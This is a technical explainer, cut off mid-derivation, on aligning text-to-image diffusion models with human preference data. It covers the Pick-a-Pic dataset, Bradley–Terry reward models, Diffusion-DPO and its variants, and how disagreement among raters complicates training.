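# Aligning diffusion models with diverse or conflicting human preferences

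## Image diffusion models and the preference data used to tune them

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Text-to-image diffusion models, such as those in the Stable Diffusion family, use a written prompt to guide this process. Developers first train the network on a very large collection of captioned pictures, so its output resembles those pictures, which is often not what people want. A plausible image can still leave out half of the prompt, get the light wrong or look dull. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) uses "alignment" to mean the further training with which developers try to bring a model's output closer to what people want.

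Most data on what people want comes from showing someone two images for the same prompt and asking them to pick one. People differ in what they pick, and one image may have better composition while the other follows the prompt more closely. The data records only which image was picked, and the usual training loss treats that choice as certain.

### Adding noise and predicting it

To train the network, developers take finished images and spoil them with noise. Write x_0 for a finished image and x_t for the noisy image at level t, where t runs from 0 (no noise) to T (pure noise). Forward noising produces x_t by the formula

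x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each value in the image. The number α_t is the share of signal variance left at level t, and it falls from 1 at the start to almost 0 at level T. With α_t = 0.64, for instance, the noisy image is 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times the noise. The formula gives the image at any noise level without computing the levels in between.

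*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that diffusion models could produce high-quality images, using T = 1000 noise levels. In that paper, ᾱ_t denotes the quantity above and plain α_t denotes the share that survives a single step, so the notation needs checking when comparing formulas from different papers.

The network has the opposite job. It takes the noisy image, the level t and the prompt c, and it predicts the noise. Each round of training picks an image and a level at random, draws ε, forms x_t and measures how far the prediction missed:

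L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

Here ε_θ is the network, θ is its adjustable parameters, and E is the average over images, noise levels and noise draws. Ho and colleagues derived this squared error from a bound on the probability that the model assigns to the training images. The exact bound gives each noise level its own weight. They dropped the weights, which shifted training effort from nearly clean images towards noisier ones and improved the pictures. On CIFAR10, a standard set of tiny photographs, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, fell from 13.51 to 3.17. The weighted version still modelled probability slightly better. Denoising error is therefore closely related to image probability but not equivalent to it, and preference methods for diffusion models rely heavily on this relation.

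A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the finished image, because the forward formula can be solved for x_0:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t, c)) / √α_t

If a pixel has the value 0.5 and the noise draw is 1.0, its noisy value at α_t = 0.64 is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.0. If the network predicts 0.9 for the noise, the estimate of the clean pixel is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.575, slightly brighter than the true value. *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) sets out the general result that minimising the error in the noise also minimises the error in the estimated clean image. The squared error in the image is (1 − α_t)/α_t times the squared error in the noise. This factor is about 0.56 in the example but 24 when α_t is 0.04, so near pure noise even a good noise prediction gives only a rough estimate of the image.

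### Random and deterministic samplers

A sampler is the procedure that turns noise into an image by applying the trained network repeatedly. It draws x_T at random, uses the network to estimate the noise in it, removes some of that noise to get a slightly cleaner image, and repeats. The sampler of Ho and colleagues adds a small amount of new random noise after each step, so the same starting noise can lead to different images. It is also slow because it runs the network once for each of the 1000 noise levels.

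Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found a whole family of samplers that work with the same trained network. One step of any of them is

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · x̂_0 + √(1 − α_{t−1} − σ_t²) · ε_θ(x_t, t, c) + σ_t · z

where z is fresh noise and σ_t sets how much of it enters. The step estimates the finished image and then puts back the amount of noise that belongs at the next level down. A particular positive choice of σ_t gives the random sampler of Ho and colleagues. Setting σ_t to zero removes the last term and gives the DDIM sampler, which is deterministic: the starting noise and the prompt settle everything that follows. In the one-pixel example, a DDIM step to a level with α_{t−1} = 0.81 gives 0.9 × 0.575 + 0.436 × 0.9, or about 0.91, down from 1.0.

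The training loss depends only on how noisy each x_t is, not on the path between noise levels, so a sampler can also skip most of the levels. Song and colleagues produced good images 10 to 50 times faster this way. They found that DDIM runs of different lengths from the same starting noise produced images with similar large-scale features, which suggests that the starting noise determines much of the content.

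A model's trajectory is the sequence of noisy images it passes through from x_T to x_0. Applying the forward noising formula to a finished image does not recover this trajectory, because the formula adds noise that played no part in generating the image. The result is a plausible noisy version of the image that the sampler most likely never produced. The DDIM sampler has no random term, so one can instead run it approximately backwards from the finished image, which is called DDIM inversion.

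### Compressed images, guidance and the models in use

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that training the strongest pixel-based models took 150 to 1,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor, much of it spent on detail too fine for anyone to notice. To reduce this computation, they first trained a separate pair of networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder shrinks the image to a smaller grid of numbers, all the noising and denoising happens on that grid, and the decoder turns the result back into pixels in one pass. In these models, x_0 and x_t stand for the compressed image. A text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers, and layers inside the denoising network combine those numbers with the image at every step.

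A prompt supplied in this way often has too little influence on the image. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed randomly omitting the prompt during training so that one network can predict noise with and without it. The sampler then amplifies the difference between the two predictions, using (1 + w) times the prediction with the prompt minus w times the prediction without it. A larger w improves individual images but reduces variety.

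Newer models use rectified flow, in which the noisy image lies on a straight line between image and noise, x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε with t between 0 and 1, and the network predicts the line's direction, ε − x_0. A straight path takes fewer steps to follow accurately. But *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) compared 61 training formulations and found that rectified flow outperformed ordinary noise prediction only when it was trained more often on the middle noise levels.

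Most research on preference tuning has used two older models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) reports that the denoising network has 860 million parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.6 billion in SDXL. In its user study, people picked their favourite among the outputs of four models. They chose SDXL with an extra refinement stage 48% of the time, SDXL alone 37%, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 8%. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) still trains both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL.

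Work from 2026 also uses Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which *ConceptAttention* (2025) describes as rectified-flow models. For example, *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) uses collections of human choices between images from FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, and several commercial generators. Liu and colleagues report that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 also used preference data to make the model itself, tuning its large base models with a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of images without a separate reinforcement-learning stage.

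### Pick-a-Pic and the preference pair

Most of this research uses preference data from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset that Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected through a web application. They advertised the application on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and users came to make pictures and were not paid to judge them. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked the better one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one and the user chose again, until they changed the prompt. Each comparison that didn't end in a tie is a preference pair, meaning two images for the same prompt with one labelled the winner and the other the loser.

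By the time of the paper, 6,394 users had made 968,965 judgments on 66,798 prompts. Kirstain and colleagues capped the number of judgments per person, raising the cap from time to time, and banned anyone who clicked through images implausibly fast. The dataset also includes anonymous user identifiers, as *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) notes, so researchers can group choices by person, but most training on the data ignores the identifiers.

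The images in Pick-a-Pic came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5) and variants of SDXL, with various guidance strengths. None came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself, so tuning that model on Pick-a-Pic means training it on images that other models made.

The second release, Pick-a-Pic v2, has about a million examples. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *InPO*, follow the usual practice of excluding roughly 12% of the pairs, those for which no preference could be determined. That leaves 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts, or about 14 pairs per prompt, and *FestDPO* (2026) gives the same two figures. (*Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) puts the v2 training set at 959,040 pairs. If that count includes the ties, the excluded share is nearer 11%.)

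This filter removes the recorded ties, in which a user said that neither image was clearly better, so the remaining data make users look more decisive than they were. Yet Kirstain and colleagues had tried versions of the application without a tie button and found that offering one improved agreement between raters.

The filter also leaves in some close calls. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) discards the ties in Pick-a-Pic, groups the remaining judgments by prompt and by the two models that made the images, and estimates how lopsided each group is. A good number of the groups are nearly even, and the median margin among these is 0.045, meaning that the favoured side would win about 54 or 55 times in 100. An image pair from such a group is still labelled with a winner and a loser, just like a pair on which almost everyone would agree.

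The data have other problems that handling ties more carefully would not fix. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* that gender stereotypes in Pick-a-Pic v2 may lead a tuned model to draw overly feminised figures for neutral prompts.

### From choices to scores

To learn from pairs, a training method needs some rule that connects images to the chance of winning. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that each image has one score r for a given prompt, and that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the scores:

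P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose image A scores 2 and image B scores 1. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so A should win about 73% of comparisons with B. If a third image C scores 0, B should beat C at the same rate, and A should beat C about 88% of the time.

The model thus allows for uncertain choices but not for disagreement about the order. If two groups rank A and B in opposite ways, the model represents only their average. When the groups are equal in size, A and B get the same score, as they would if nobody could tell them apart.

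The scores are unknown, so researchers estimate them with a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an image and returns a single score. They train it on human choices by minimising −log σ(r_winner − r_loser). In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B, so a surprising choice changes the scores much more than an expected one. A trained reward model can rank images, guide further training of the image generator or replace human judges in an evaluation.

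PickScore is the reward model that Kirstain and colleagues trained on the first release of Pick-a-Pic. They started from CLIP, a network that turns texts and images into lists of numbers that are similar when a text and an image match, and adjusted it so that this similarity predicted users' choices. The training took less than an hour on eight processors. They kept the ties, giving each image a target probability of 0.5, so PickScore's training data included information that the filtered version of the dataset lacks.

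Papers on preference tuning usually report PickScore alongside four other automatic scores. The table gives median scores from Lu and colleagues' work on smoothing. They scored images that the two older models generated from the same 3,200 test prompts before any preference tuning.

| Score | What it measures | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | How strongly Pick-a-Pic users would tend to favour the image for its prompt | 20.83 | 22.75 |
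| HPSv2.1 | The same kind of preference, estimated from a different collection of human choices | 23.61 | 28.45 |
| ImageReward | Overall human preference, learned from annotators' rankings of images for a prompt | −0.078 | 0.881 |
| LAION aesthetic score | How attractive people would find the image, whatever the prompt was | 5.390 | 6.114 |
| CLIP score | How closely the image matches the words of the prompt | 34.71 | 38.36 |

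Each score has its own scale, so point gains can't be compared across rows. PickScore, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward are reward models in the sense above. The LAION aesthetic score takes no prompt as input, and the CLIP score comes from a network trained to match captions to images, without human preference data.

HPSv2 was trained on the Human Preference Dataset v2. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the dataset contains 798,090 choices over 433,760 image pairs, with prompts and images deliberately taken from varied sources. The PyPI page for the software package, *HPS v2* (2023), lists version 2.1 as a 2024 update trained on higher-quality data.

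Kirstain and colleagues tested how well such scores predict individual choices on 500 held-out examples from Pick-a-Pic. Their measure gives half a point when either the prediction or the user's answer is a tie, which raises the score for random guessing to 56.8%. PickScore, which had the advantage of training on the same kind of data, reached 70.5%. The first version of HPS reached 66.7%, ImageReward 61.1% and CLIP 60.8%, while an aesthetic predictor did no better than chance. Human experts, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, scored 68.0%. They saw the prompt and the two images but did not know what the prompt's writer had in mind.

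## How a preference pair becomes a training loss

One way to use preference data is to train a reward model on the pairs, then adjust the image generator until its images score higher. The second stage usually uses reinforcement learning, which repeatedly generates images, scores them and updates the generator. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) that for language models the two stages reduce to one ordinary training loss on the pairs. Bram Wallace and colleagues then adapted DPO to diffusion models as Diffusion-DPO. Most later methods for tuning on Pick-a-Pic modify the Diffusion-DPO loss.

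### Reward with a penalty for moving away

Both routes start from the same goal. Write p_θ(x_0 | c) for the probability that the model being tuned makes image x_0 for prompt c. Write p_ref(x_0 | c) for the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. The goal is to maximise

E[r(x_0, c)] − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

The first term is the average score of the tuned model's images. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p_θ / p_ref) over those same images. It is zero when the two models have the same distribution and grows as they diverge, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because a reward model is accurate only on outputs similar to those it was fitted to, and because without it the tuned model could collapse onto a few high-scoring outputs.

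This problem has an exact solution. Moving the score inside the logarithm turns the objective into

−β · KL(p_θ ‖ p*) + β · log Z(c), where p*(x_0 | c) = p_ref(x_0 | c) · exp(r(x_0, c)/β) / Z(c)

Z(c) is the number that makes the probabilities p* add up to 1, and it does not depend on the tuned model. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the best model is p*. p* multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to make images A and B, and A scores one point higher. The best model then makes A about 2.7 times as often as B if β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often if β = 0.1.

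Nobody can compute p* directly, because Z(c) adds up a term for every possible image. But the formula also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x_0, c) = β · log [p*(x_0 | c) / p_ref(x_0 | c)] + β · log Z(c)

Apart from a constant for the prompt, an image's score is β times the log of how much likelier the best model is to make it than the reference model. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. DPO puts the tuned model in place of p* and trains it to make the recorded choices probable:

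L_DPO = −log σ(h), where h = β · log [p_θ(x_0^w | c) / p_ref(x_0^w | c)] − β · log [p_θ(x_0^l | c) / p_ref(x_0^l | c)]

The superscripts w and l mark the winner and the loser, and h is the margin. This is the loss for training a reward model, with a log-ratio of probabilities in place of the reward network's output. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the log-ratio can represent any reward function up to a shift that depends only on the prompt and so doesn't affect preferences. The derivation keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption that everyone's choices depend on a single score for each image.

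### From images to trajectories

A language model can compute the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. A diffusion model has no such shortcut, because many different trajectories can end in the same image. The image's probability is a sum over all of them:

p_θ(x_0 | c) = ∫ p_θ(x_{0:T} | c) dx_{1:T}

Here x_{0:T} is a whole trajectory, from the finished image to pure noise. The integral runs over every possible value of every noisy image along the way and cannot be evaluated in practice.

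The probability of a single trajectory is much easier. The random sampler draws each x_{t−1} from a Gaussian centred on a point that the network computes from x_t, so the probability of a trajectory is a product with one Gaussian factor per step. Diffusion-DPO therefore attaches the reward to a trajectory and not to the final image alone, as *PopAlign* (2024) explains. The image's reward is then the average over the trajectories that could have produced it. The KL penalty compares the two models' trajectories in the same way, and the earlier algebra goes through unchanged:

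L = −log σ( β · E[ log (p_θ(x_{0:T}^w) / p_ref(x_{0:T}^w)) − log (p_θ(x_{0:T}^l) / p_ref(x_{0:T}^l)) ] )

The average E is over trajectories by which the tuned model could have reached these two images. The formula omits the prompt for brevity. It is impractical because the average is inside the sigmoid, so each update would need complete trajectories. There is also no direct way to sample a trajectory from the tuned model that ends in a chosen image.

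The log-ratio for a trajectory is the sum of T single-step log-ratios, or T times their average. Because −log σ is convex, its value at an average is never more than the average of its values (Jensen's inequality). Moving the average outside −log σ thus gives an upper bound on the loss, which training can minimise by picking one noise level at random each time. The bound is sometimes loose. If the margin is 0 at one noise level and 4 at another, the loss at the average margin of 2 is 0.13, but the average of the two losses is 0.36. So minimising the bound favours a preference spread across all noise levels over one concentrated in a few.

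Diffusion-DPO replaces the missing trajectories, the noisy images that the tuned model would have passed through, with noisy images made by forward noising. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) applies Jensen's inequality before making this substitution, while *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies it after. Both arrive at the same loss. Jensen's inequality gives a true upper bound, but the substitution is an approximation that can err in either direction, so the final loss is not strictly an upper bound on the loss above.

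With forward noising, the rest of the calculation has exact formulas. Given x_0 and x_t, the distribution of x_{t−1} is a known Gaussian. The tuned and reference models each give a Gaussian for x_{t−1} too, and the derivation assumes that all three have the same variance. The KL divergence between two of these Gaussians is then the squared distance between their means, divided by twice the variance. Each model's mean depends on its noise prediction, so the squared distance between that mean and the known Gaussian's mean is the squared error in the predicted noise times a number that depends only on t.

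### The four denoising errors

Write e_θ^w for the tuned model's squared error on the noisy winner, ‖ε^w − ε_θ(x_t^w, t, c)‖², and e_ref^w for the reference model's error on the same noisy image. With e_θ^l and e_ref^l for the loser, the Diffusion-DPO loss is

L = −E[log σ(h)], where h = −B · [(e_θ^w − e_ref^w) − (e_θ^l − e_ref^l)]

The coefficient B combines β, the number of steps T and a noise-level weight that most implementations treat as a constant. For each update, the training program takes a pair, picks a noise level, adds noise to both images and runs both networks on each. It doesn't need to generate any images. *Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) describes training as lowering the error on the winner relative to the reference model and raising the error on the loser.

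The table shows the loss for several possible states of the tuned model, assuming the reference model's error is 1.00 on both images and B is 100. The last column gives the gradient factor, σ(−h), which scales the update.

| State of the tuned model | Winner's error | Loser's error | Margin h | Loss | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
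| Winner better, loser worse | 0.98 | 1.01 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| Both worse | 1.02 | 1.05 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| Wrong order | 1.01 | 0.98 | −3 | 3.049 | 0.953 |

In the second row, the winner's error has fallen by 0.02 and the loser's has risen by 0.01. The bracket is −0.02 − 0.01 = −0.03, and multiplying by −100 gives a margin of 3.

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

∇L = B · σ(−h) · ∇(e_θ^w − e_θ^l)

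Li and colleagues interpret this as a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary training on chosen examples. Each update reduces the denoising error on the winner and increases it on the loser, and σ(−h) scales both changes. The reference model is frozen, so its denoising errors affect only this factor. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute little, while those in the wrong order contribute almost the full amount. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO without this weighting could cause a language model to produce degenerate output.

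The same loss works for rectified-flow models if errors in the predicted direction replace errors in the predicted noise. These models normally generate images deterministically, so their steps have no probabilities to compare. Li and colleagues therefore construct a random process with the same distribution of noisy images at every noise level as the deterministic one, then repeat the derivation.

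### When both errors rise

In the third row of the table, the tuned model denoises the winner worse than the reference model does. The loss is still the same as in the second row because it depends only on the difference between the change in error on the winner and the change in error on the loser. A squared error can't fall below zero but can rise without limit, so raising the error on the loser is often the easier way to widen the margin. Both images pass through the same network, so this can also raise the error on the winner.

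Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed this in practice in *Diffusion-SDPO*. As they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO, the margin grew as intended, but the errors on winners and losers both increased. With longer training, PickScore and HPSv2 rose, then levelled off or fell, and the images developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports a similar effect in a small language model, where the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers can both fall while the gap between them widens.

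Fu and colleagues' remedy is to scale down the loser's part of the update. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two errors. An update subtracts g_w and adds λ · g_l, where λ is the weight on the loser. For a small step, the winner's error does not rise as long as

λ ≤ ‖g_w‖² / (g_w · g_l)

whenever the dot product in the denominator is positive. If ‖g_w‖² is 1 and the dot product is 2, λ must be at most 0.5. If the dot product is zero or negative, the loser's part cannot hurt the winner and keeps its full weight. Computing these gradients over all the network's parameters lengthened a training step from 184 to 314 seconds, so the method uses gradients with respect to the network's output and multiplies the limit by a safety factor. For Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, this factor was 0.1.

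On the HPSv2 test prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached a PickScore of 21.74 and an ImageReward of 0.62 with the change, up from 21.31 and 0.17 with plain Diffusion-DPO. A fixed value of λ achieved roughly two-thirds of the improvement in PickScore and HPSv2, so much of the benefit comes from giving the loser less weight. Supervised fine-tuning on the winners alone did about as well, with a PickScore of 21.68 and an ImageReward of 0.66.

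The result was different for SDXL. Fine-tuning on winners lowered its PickScore from 22.90 to 22.28, while the modified Diffusion-DPO raised it slightly, to 23.08. Many of the winning images in Pick-a-Pic came from models weaker than SDXL, so imitating them makes SDXL worse, though it can still learn from comparisons between them and the losers. The guarantee holds only for small steps, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it weakens where the loss curves sharply.

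### What β and the reference model restrain

In the original objective, β sets the penalty for distance from the reference model. The Diffusion-DPO loss has no separate penalty term, so β acts only through the coefficient B. The margin reaches 3 when the relative errors differ by 0.03 with B = 100, or by 0.003 with B = 1,000. A large β therefore makes the gradient factor shrink while the tuned model is still close to the reference, and a small β lets training move the model further away. This effect does not prevent drift that affects both images, as the third row of the table shows.

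The values of β in use are large. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) follows the original work in setting β to 3,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5,000 for SDXL. Li and colleagues point out that β also multiplies the whole gradient, so it controls both how soon a pair counts as separated and how large the updates are. Developers compensate with very small learning rates, around 10⁻⁸, and a cap on gradient size.

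Li and colleagues' Linear-DPO removes the outer B and replaces the sigmoid factor with the line 0.5 − 0.2h, limited to values between 0.01 and 1. The line and the sigmoid are close over much of their range. At a margin of 1 they give 0.30 and 0.27, and at a margin of 2 they give 0.10 and 0.12. Removing B and adding the floor of 0.01 are larger changes. The floor keeps pairs contributing a little however wide their margin becomes. Raising it too far led to over-optimisation, in which further training raises a preference score without improving the images for people.

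Linear-DPO also updates the reference model during training. After each update to the tuned model, the reference becomes γ times the old reference plus (1 − γ) times the tuned model. This relaxes the restraint, because the tuned model now has to stay near a recent average of itself instead of the original model. When γ was 0.9 or 0.99, the reference followed the tuned model quickly, and PickScore was lower than with a fixed reference. The best value was 0.995. On Pick-a-Pic test prompts, the full method raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's PickScore to 21.77, against 21.19 for Diffusion-DPO. On SDXL, the scores were 22.83 and 22.71, and on another set of prompts the two methods did not differ on HPSv3, a newer preference score.

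Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, explain why a fast-moving reference is risky. When they replaced the reference model with the current tuned model every 32 updates, prediction errors kept growing until the model could no longer make good images. Each replacement resets the tuned model's advantage over the reference to zero, so its prediction errors have to change again to produce a margin. More frequent replacement made the problem worse.

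Their solution was to estimate how far the reference had drifted from the original model and freeze it once the drift passed a threshold. They also trained more on the noisiest levels, where the signal separating winners from losers was weakest. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the resulting images beat those from ordinary Diffusion-DPO in 67% to 70% of comparisons, depending on the prompt set, when averaged over five automatic scores. With SDXL, the figure was 61%. Another method, MaPO, uses no reference model, but it scored below Diffusion-DPO in Li and colleagues' tests on SDXL.

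### Biased labels and overfitting

Two papers from 2026 trace the loss's failures to other causes. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* examines what happens when developers save money by having a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, label most of the pairs. The labelling model makes systematic mistakes. Qwen2.5-VL tended to choose images with a coherent subject and consistent style, and gave too little weight to the photographic realism that people wanted. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many pairs, but these mistakes repeatedly favour the same kinds of image, so a loss that treats every label as certain trains the generator to produce more of them.

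The proposed correction trains on machine labels for every pair and then uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate and remove the bias. Take one human-labelled pair, with m for the machine's label and z for the person's, each 0 or 1 depending on which image won. If people labelled n_h of the n pairs, chosen at random, the training target for this pair becomes

m + (n / n_h) · (z − m)

When the two labels agree, the target is that label. When they disagree and people labelled a quarter of the pairs, the correction is multiplied by four, counting once for this pair and three times for similar mistakes that nobody checked. If the pairs that people label are chosen at random, the loss equals, on average, the loss that human labels for every pair would give.

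In one test, Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on 1,250 human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic reached a PickScore of 21.76. Adding 3,750 machine-labelled pairs lowered the score to 21.71 without the correction and raised it to 21.91 with it, about the same as using human labels for all 5,000 pairs (21.88). About 20 people then compared the outputs blind. Excluding ties, they preferred the corrected model to the uncorrected one 54.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.4% to 57.7%), a small but statistically significant improvement. The method treats human labels as the truth, so it can correct machine labels that differ from them but doesn't address disagreements among people.

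Jiang and colleagues argue that the problem is overfitting. They built a toy dataset of points in eight round clusters, labelled half of them good and half bad, and tuned a very small diffusion model on random pairs. Even in this simple setting, Diffusion-DPO did not match the ideal distribution. With longer training, the generated points collapsed onto only part of it.

Their solution borrows from classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the difference between predictions with and without the prompt. They treat the tuned model as the version "with preferences" and the reference model as the version without, and at each sampling step they use

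ε_ref + w · (ε_tuned − ε_ref)

The user can then increase w after training, so even a lightly tuned model can have a strong effect. In a second version, they fine-tune one model on winners and another on losers with the ordinary denoising loss, and add w times the difference between their predictions to ε_ref. They show that this is equivalent to dropping the gradient factor from DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues found language models needed. Here the two models train separately for only 500 steps each, and neither has to increase a denoising error.

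Diffusion-DPO's images beat those of the original SDXL 65.2% of the time, averaged over six automatic scores and two sets of prompts. The two guidance methods reached 70.3% and 70.8%. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the first method only matched Diffusion-DPO (63.7% against 63.8%), while the second reached 68.8%. Scores improved as w rose to about 6, then declined. Running two networks doubles generation time, but a single network can be trained to imitate their combined prediction.

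### Training against a reward model instead

Developers can also keep a separate reward model and train the generator to produce images that it scores highly. If the reward model is differentiable, they can backpropagate the score through the sampling steps. This shows how to change each image to raise its score, but it takes a lot of memory. Policy-gradient methods such as *DPOK* (2023) need only the score: they generate images and make the denoising steps that led to high scores more probable. Online methods based on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) generate several images for each prompt and compare each score with the group's average. These approaches learn from the generator's current output, whereas Diffusion-DPO learns from a fixed collection of images that other models may have produced. They must therefore generate images throughout training. Li and colleagues cite the computation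 this takes and the dependence on a good reward model as the main drawbacks, and Kang and colleagues add unstable training and over-optimisation. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless describe DPO methods as often less competitive than reinforcement learning. Changing the training algorithm does not help with disagreement between people if the reward model still gives each image a single score.

### A one-bit label and random noise

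The Diffusion-DPO loss has two weaknesses that better control of β or the reference model would not fix. One is that the label records which image won but not how close the choice was. Suppose 55% of people would choose the winner in one pair and 95% would in another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the correct margins are log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, and log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. But each pair usually has a single label, and −log σ(h) keeps falling as the margin h grows, so neither pair's loss has a minimum at the correct margin. When the close pair reaches 0.2, its gradient factor is still 0.45, only slightly below its initial value of 0.50. Only conflicting evidence from other pairs can limit how far its margin grows. Smoothing methods give such a pair less weight by using a soft label, which is an estimated probability that the winner is preferred.

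The other weak point is the random noise. Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* that the targets ε^w and ε^l depend only on the finished images and random draws, not on the steps the model takes to generate an image. The loss uses a preference about finished images to train the model to predict one random noise pattern more accurately and another less accurately. A new draw for the same pair gives different noisy images and different errors, and in the example above, errors that differed by only 0.03 gave margins of 0 and 3. Inversion-based methods replace the random draw with an estimate of the model's own trajectory.

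## Why people's disagreements are hard to fit

A preference pair usually records one person's choice, and another person might choose differently. In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 25 people which image was better in a Pick-a-Pic pair made for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration". Eighteen chose the image that the dataset records as the loser. Diffusion-DPO trains on the recorded choice without accounting for possible disagreement.

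### Four sources of uncertain labels

A label comparing two images can be uncertain because someone made a careless mistake, the images are about equally good, people have different tastes, or each image is better in a different way. Any of these can produce a seven-to-three vote, but they need different remedies.

In one mistaken label that Zhang and colleagues describe, for a prompt about the Titanic sinking into a glass of water, the recorded winner has lower quality and matches the prompt less well than the loser. Collecting more labels for the same pair and taking the majority reduces random mistakes, but not mistakes that most people share. If each person errs at random 20% of the time, a majority of three people is wrong about 10% of the time and a majority of nine about 2%.

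When two images are nearly equal, it takes many labels to measure the difference between them. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level takes about 2.63/δ² choices, where δ is the distance between the true win rate and one half. That is 66 choices for a 70–30 split and about 1,300 for a 54.5–45.5 split. In 14.2% of Pick-a-Pic's comparisons, the split is no more lopsided than 60–40. Settling these cases has little practical value, since either image would do.

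When people's tastes differ, more anonymous labels give a better estimate of how many people prefer each image, but researchers can't tell who prefers which without knowing which choices came from the same person. Repeated choices by the same person also help to separate taste from indecision. A seven-to-three split between images A and B reflects taste if seven people would always pick A and three would always pick B, but indecision if each of the ten would pick A on seven days out of ten.

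One person's judgments vary. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) compared repeated ratings from one person and found them reasonably coherent but partly random. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) reports that an AI system predicted a person's ratings better than other people could, and better than the same person could at a later date. How much people disagree also depends on what they are judging. According to research summarised in *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026), people largely share preferences for faces and landscapes but differ more over artworks and architecture. Prompts for fantasy illustrations may therefore attract more disagreement than prompts for portrait photographs.

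The remaining source of uncertainty is that qualities can conflict, as when one image follows the prompt and the other looks better. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave annotators written rules for such trade-offs. This makes labels more consistent, but partly because annotators apply the researchers' priorities instead of their own. In the study with the repeated ratings, the community representatives found it hard to compare images that failed in different ways, so the researchers asked them to rate images one at a time.

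Researchers cannot learn which quality decided each choice by collecting more overall choices between images, but they can by asking about each quality separately. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes a dataset whose annotators judged attractiveness and match to the prompt separately. If different qualities decide different comparisons, the choices can form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no single score can represent.

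### What the loss does with a split vote

Suppose that seven of ten people prefer image A to image B and that training uses all ten labels. With h as the margin in favour of A, the average loss is

L(h) = −0.7 · log σ(h) − 0.3 · log σ(−h)

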